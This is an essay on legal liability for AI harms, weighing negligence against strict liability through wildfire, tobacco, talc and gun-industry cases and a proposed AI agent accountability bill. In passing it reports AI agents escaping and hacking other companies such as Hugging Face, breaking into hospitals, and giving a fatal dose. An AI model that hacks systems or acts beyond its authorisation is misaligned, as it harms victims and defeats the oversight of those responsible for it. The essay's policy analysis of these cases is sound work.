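In the 1990s, several countries considered reforming their malpractice laws, and physicians' organizations lobbied for strict liability even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira explain in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that insurance usually pays a physician's damages but can't repair the physician's reputation. In a negligence trial, the lawyers argue about whether a competent physician would have avoided the injury, so if the patient wins, future patients can infer that this physician is worse than others. Under strict liability, the lawyers argue mostly about whether the treatment caused the injury. Good physicians sometimes cause injuries too, so losing reveals less about a physician's competence.

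The same reasoning applies to companies. Customers who learn that a company was careless may buy less from it, and regulators and job applicants may also take the carelessness into account. Jacob and Shapira use this to answer the standard economic claim that negligence law does not affect activity levels. They argue that negligence law reduces careless companies' activity by reducing demand for what they sell. Ramakrishnan adds that several studies have found that fear of harm to their reputation deters companies more than having to pay damages does.

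The chatbot suits against OpenAI show what conduct plaintiffs look for when they have to prove carelessness, although the complaints' claims are still allegations. According to complaints that Ramakrishnan cites, Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day and "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time to test the model. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. A family wouldn't need evidence of such conduct if it only had to prove that ChatGPT caused a death.

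But the suits also suggest that strict liability and negligence differ less than the theory implies. Adam Raine's parents plead both, and they still make detailed allegations about OpenAI's conduct, as Ramakrishnan would expect of plaintiffs who hope for punitive damages. Some of the information was already public. In July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued, The Washington Post reported on the single week of safety testing. If the case reaches trial, it could add sworn testimony and internal documents.

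Companies have good reason to end a lawsuit before it reveals much about their conduct. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators. When a negligence case settles this way, the court never decides whether the company took reasonable care.

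A trial about carelessness can also mislead people. *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* points out that an inquiry into fault gives outsiders better information only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough, and that otherwise the inquiry adds noise. Suppose two experts disagree about whether another month of testing would have revealed a model's dangerous behavior, and the jury has to guess which is right. Customers would learn little about the developer from the verdict.

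Reputation also protects strangers less, since they aren't the developer's customers. A business choosing a model might even prefer one that refuses fewer requests. Jacob and Shapira's argument is therefore a good reason to keep some inquiry into fault when chatbots harm their users, but a weaker reason to reject strict liability for catastrophes. A legislature could also get much of the same information by requiring companies to report serious incidents.

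### PG&E and the California wildfires

California already has a form of strict liability for companies that millions of people depend on. The state constitution requires compensation when public use takes or damages private property, and owners can sue for it in a claim called inverse condemnation. In 1999 a California appeals court applied the rule to a privately owned electricity company. If such a company's power line starts a fire, the company has to pay for the burned property even if it maintained the line with reasonable care. The rule doesn't cover deaths or injuries, which fall under ordinary tort law.

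The courts reasoned that everyone benefits from electricity, so the company could spread the cost of fires among its customers. But electricity companies need permission from state regulators to raise their rates. In 2017 the regulators refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for fires from 2007, because they thought the company had managed its equipment badly.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) serves about 16 million people in northern and central California. In October 2017 a series of fires there killed 44 people. State investigators blamed PG&E's equipment for most of the major fires, but not for the deadliest one. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, including most of the town of Paradise.

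PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 29 January 2019, estimating that it might owe more than $30 billion for the fires. It eventually agreed to pay $25.5 billion.

| Who received it | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A trust for fire victims | $13.5 billion | Half in cash and half in PG&E shares |
| Insurers that had paid fire claims, and investors who had bought those insurers' rights | $11 billion | Cash |
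| Local governments and other public bodies | $1 billion | Cash |

The trust received about 22% of PG&E. When the company left bankruptcy on 1 July 2020, those shares were worth a little over $4 billion instead of the intended $6.75 billion. The share price later recovered. The trust sold its shares in stages and paid victims in installments, and by 2024 it was paying about 70% of the value of approved claims.

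This is far more than victims usually get from a bankrupt company, but it gave them an awkward financial stake in PG&E's success. While the trust held the shares, another fire or a strict regulatory decision could have reduced their compensation. Families who accepted shares in an AI developer might likewise lose money if the government suspended the model that had killed their relatives.

Liability hurt PG&E's owners. A share cost almost $70 shortly before the 2017 fires and about $9 when the company left bankruptcy. It is less clear that liability made the company more careful. PG&E was also on criminal probation for the five years to January 2022, because a jury had convicted it of safety violations after a gas pipeline exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. When the probation ended, Judge William Alsup, who had supervised it, wrote that PG&E had set at least 31 wildfires and killed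 113 people during that time. He called the company "a continuing menace to California". We don't know how many fires PG&E would have caused if it had expected to pay nothing for them, so its record doesn't prove that liability had no effect.

One change in PG&E's behavior does look like a response to liability. In October 2019, during dry, windy weather, it cut off power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses so that its lines wouldn't start fires. PG&E would have had to pay for burned houses, but it had much less reason to fear claims for spoiled food or medical equipment that stopped working. In 2023 California's supreme court rejected a class action over the shutoffs. Some of the shutoffs probably prevented terrible fires, but PG&E didn't bear most of the losses they caused. An AI developer that was strictly liable for its model's mistakes but owed nothing for withdrawing it could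 likewise withdraw the model to avoid liability, even if hospitals had come to rely on it.

### When the public can't do without the company

California's legislature kept strict liability after the bankruptcy. In July 2019 it created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion, half from electricity customers and half from shareholders of the state's three large private electricity companies. The fund helps a company pay claims when a fire costs more than $1 billion. The company has to repay the fund only if regulators decide that it acted unreasonably. Repayment is capped, but the cap doesn't apply if the company consciously disregarded safety. Regulators start by presuming that a company with a current state safety certificate acted reasonably.

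Homeowners can therefore still collect without proving carelessness, but whether the company bears the cost depends on a test much like the one for negligence. The arrangement benefits homeowners and helps companies avoid bankruptcy, but it also makes customers help pay for fires, including some that a company caused carelessly. In September 2025, after a deadly fire near Los Angeles threatened to exhaust the fund, the legislature added $18 billion, again splitting the cost between customers and shareholders.

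Investors had expected the state to help even before PG&E went bankrupt. In September 2018 California passed a law that could let PG&E charge customers for some of the costs of the 2017 fires if it couldn't afford to pay them. After the Camp Fire started in November, PG&E's shares collapsed. Michael Picker, the state's chief utility regulator, said publicly that he didn't want the company to go bankrupt, and the next day its shares rose by more than a third. The investors who bought them were too optimistic, since PG&E filed for bankruptcy ten weeks later, but they had reason to think that the state wouldn't make the company pay everything it owed for the fires.

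A company has less reason to prevent a disaster if it expects the government to help afterwards, a problem economists sometimes call charity hazard. Suppose a disaster with a 1% chance of happening would cost a developer's owners $50 billion. A precaution that halves the risk is then worth $250 million to them. If they expect government help to reduce their loss to $30 billion, the precaution is worth only $150 million, so they would no longer spend $200 million on it.

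Trout thinks frontier AI could develop this problem if a disaster were large enough to force the government to respond and officials considered the industry essential to the economy or national security. Besides a bailout, the government might pay for the emergency response, lend the company money on easy terms or give it a large contract. Trout also notes that a disaster could instead turn the government against the industry. He found that the companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill seem to have received little such help afterward.

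An AI developer is easier to replace than PG&E. A family in Paradise couldn't choose another company's power lines, but a hospital can often switch to another company's model. Switching could become harder if businesses and government agencies built their work around one developer's agents. Even then, a government can protect the public by keeping the service running while letting shareholders lose their investment. Investors would have more reason to expect those losses if this policy were written into law before a disaster.

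### How companies avoid the full cost

Companies can also keep disputes out of court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have required most disputes to go to private arbitration and barred class actions. This limits what users can do, and because arbitration is usually much less public than a trial, it also limits what outsiders learn. Jacob, Kaplan and Shapira (2024) argue for resolving disputes openly and discuss mandatory arbitration among their lessons for regulators. Arbitration is mainly a problem for people who use the model themselves. The hospital families never accepted any terms, so OpenAI couldn't use such a clause against them.

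Business customers may have to accept contracts that pass the risk to them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Even a company that can afford to pay may try to use bankruptcy to avoid lawsuits. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, then worth about $400 billion, moved tens of thousands of claims that its talc had caused cancer into a new subsidiary, while denying that the talc was dangerous. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy within days, which halted the lawsuits. In January 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy because the subsidiary wasn't in financial distress, and judges rejected two more attempts, the last in March 2025. A frontier developer would probably have trouble doing the same, but the attempts still delayed the talc plaintiffs' cases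 for years, and some plaintiffs died during the delay.

Settlements can even leave a company better protected from competition. In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states, which wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to restrict their advertising and to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. But each annual payment depended on how many cigarettes they went on to sell, so it worked much like a tax. The largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid for much of the settlement.

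Higher prices gave smaller companies that hadn't signed the agreement a chance to undercut those that had. The agreement gave the states a reason to prevent this, because their income depended on the signatories' market share. Once the signatories had lost two percentage points, each further point they lost because of the settlement could cut the annual payments by 3%, so a seven-point loss could cut them by 15%. A state could avoid its share of the cut by passing and enforcing a law that made the other companies put about as much per cigarette into escrow as the signatories paid. The states passed these laws, which helped protect the companies they had sued.

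The tobacco suits did much better at exposing what the companies had done. Minnesota's case, which settled separately in 1998 after a long trial, made more than 30 million pages of internal documents public. Higher prices also reduced smoking.

Something similar could happen with AI. If state attorneys general accepted a payment for each use of a model, they would have a reason to protect the developers' sales and might agree to impose the same charge on startups that had harmed nobody. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that Senator Josh Hawley opposes giving AI companies an antitrust exemption or a role in writing the rules.

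Finally, companies can ask legislators to end their liability. After more than 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. It blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. AI developers would benefit greatly from a similar law, because many of the worst harms they might be sued over would involve someone else's crime.

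Developers have the money to campaign for one. Lobbying disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports a single national policy on AI and opposes many state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

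These figures cover many subjects besides liability, and the industry doesn't spend all its money on the same side. But even the $125 million is less than a tenth of the $1.3 billion that a jury might award the hospital families. Strict liability would also give companies a stronger reason to lobby, because the more a developer expects to owe in damages, the more it could gain by changing the law.

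### Does paying for harm change who decides?

Some critics would object to strict liability even if companies always paid. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between a price, which people pay to do something the law allows, and a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. Strict liability works like a price. A developer may release a dangerous model as long as it pays for any harm, and the people who bear the risk have no say. Under negligence law, a court can at least declare that the developer did something wrong.

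Putting a price on bad behavior can also make it seem more acceptable. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began fining parents who picked up their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those centers and stayed high after the fine ended. But the fine was only a few dollars, and a company that might owe billions is unlikely to treat the debt so casually unless it thinks it will never have to pay.

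Lina Khan and David Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) criticizes a proposal to make online platforms owe their users legal duties like those a lawyer owes a client. Khan and Pozen argue that such duties would leave the platforms' business models and market dominance largely intact, and could distract legislators from stronger reforms. The objection also applies to strict liability for AI, because a developer could pay every victim and still decide alone which dangerous abilities to build and who could use them.

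Weil considers it an advantage that developers make these decisions, since they know more about their models than legislators do. He and the critics mostly agree about what strict liability does but disagree about whether a private company should make these decisions. I think the critics are right that damages can't settle that question. If a model could kill millions of people, the public has a reasonable claim to a say in its release, even if the developer could somehow pay for the consequences.

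If a regulator makes the decision, a powerful company may gain influence over the regulator. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, lists distance from interest-group politics among the advantages of the tort system. A company can spend years building friendly relations with one agency, but it can't do the same with every jury and every family that might sue. The plaintiff also has a strong reason to challenge what the company says. This is a good reason to keep lawsuits alongside regulation, but lawsuits don't fully solve the problem of influence, since Congress took away the juries' role in suits against the gun industry.

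Courts can also order a company to change how it operates. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman personally, seeking an order that would bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to Dickinson Wright. If he won, a judge would control part of OpenAI's development process. That would restrain the company much more directly than damages would, but the judge would face the same technical questions as a regulator, probably with less expert help.

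### Making individuals answer for an agent's crimes

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire. A company can't go to prison, and the court fined it about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 for each death it admitted. Prosecutors didn't charge any of its executives. Some people conclude from cases like this that the law should punish the managers.

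American hacking law would make it difficult to prosecute an AI company when its agent commits the crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the attack on Hugging Face would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to current law for charges over such attacks.

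Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI and cybersecurity, thinks this defense gets weaker each time an agent escapes. The first company could say it didn't know its agents might do such a thing, but after several attacks he doubts any company can. His argument is sensible, although a company can know that agents sometimes attack other companies without knowing that a particular agent is doing it.

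Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. It covers both developers and the operators who run agents. MeriTalk reports that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would need reasonable safeguards if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, so they couldn't protect themselves by not testing their agents.

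*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", and he has summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill doesn't go as far as making developers strictly liable for all the harm their agents cause.

| What happened | Hawley-Murphy bill | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a hospital despite reasonable safeguards | The developer isn't liable | The developer pays |
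| An agent breaks in after the developer ignored signs that it could hack and skipped reasonable safeguards | The developer is liable and could face criminal charges | The developer pays |
| An agent breaks in using an ability that the developer had no reason to suspect | The developer isn't liable | The developer pays |
| An agent gives a patient a fatal dose of medicine without hacking anything | The bill doesn't apply | The developer pays |

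The test for developers is close to negligence, so a court would again have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. That question is harder in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and experts may disagree about what would have worked. The risk of prison also makes mistakes more serious. An engineer who made an honest misjudgment shouldn't fear the same punishment as a manager who ignored repeated warnings.

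Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", but it might not reach them. MeriTalk's account mentions developers and operators, and a developer can be a company rather than a person. Unless the law made chief executives responsible for their subordinates' failures, prosecutors would also have to prove what an executive knew. That is usually difficult, and a careful executive might avoid asking for details.

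If prosecutors could make a case against an executive, though, he would have a personal reason to listen when his safety staff asked for another month of testing, even if the company was falling behind its rivals.

The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit or attempt a hacking offense. They could ask a judge to stop an agent that had tried and failed to hack a hospital, before any patients died.
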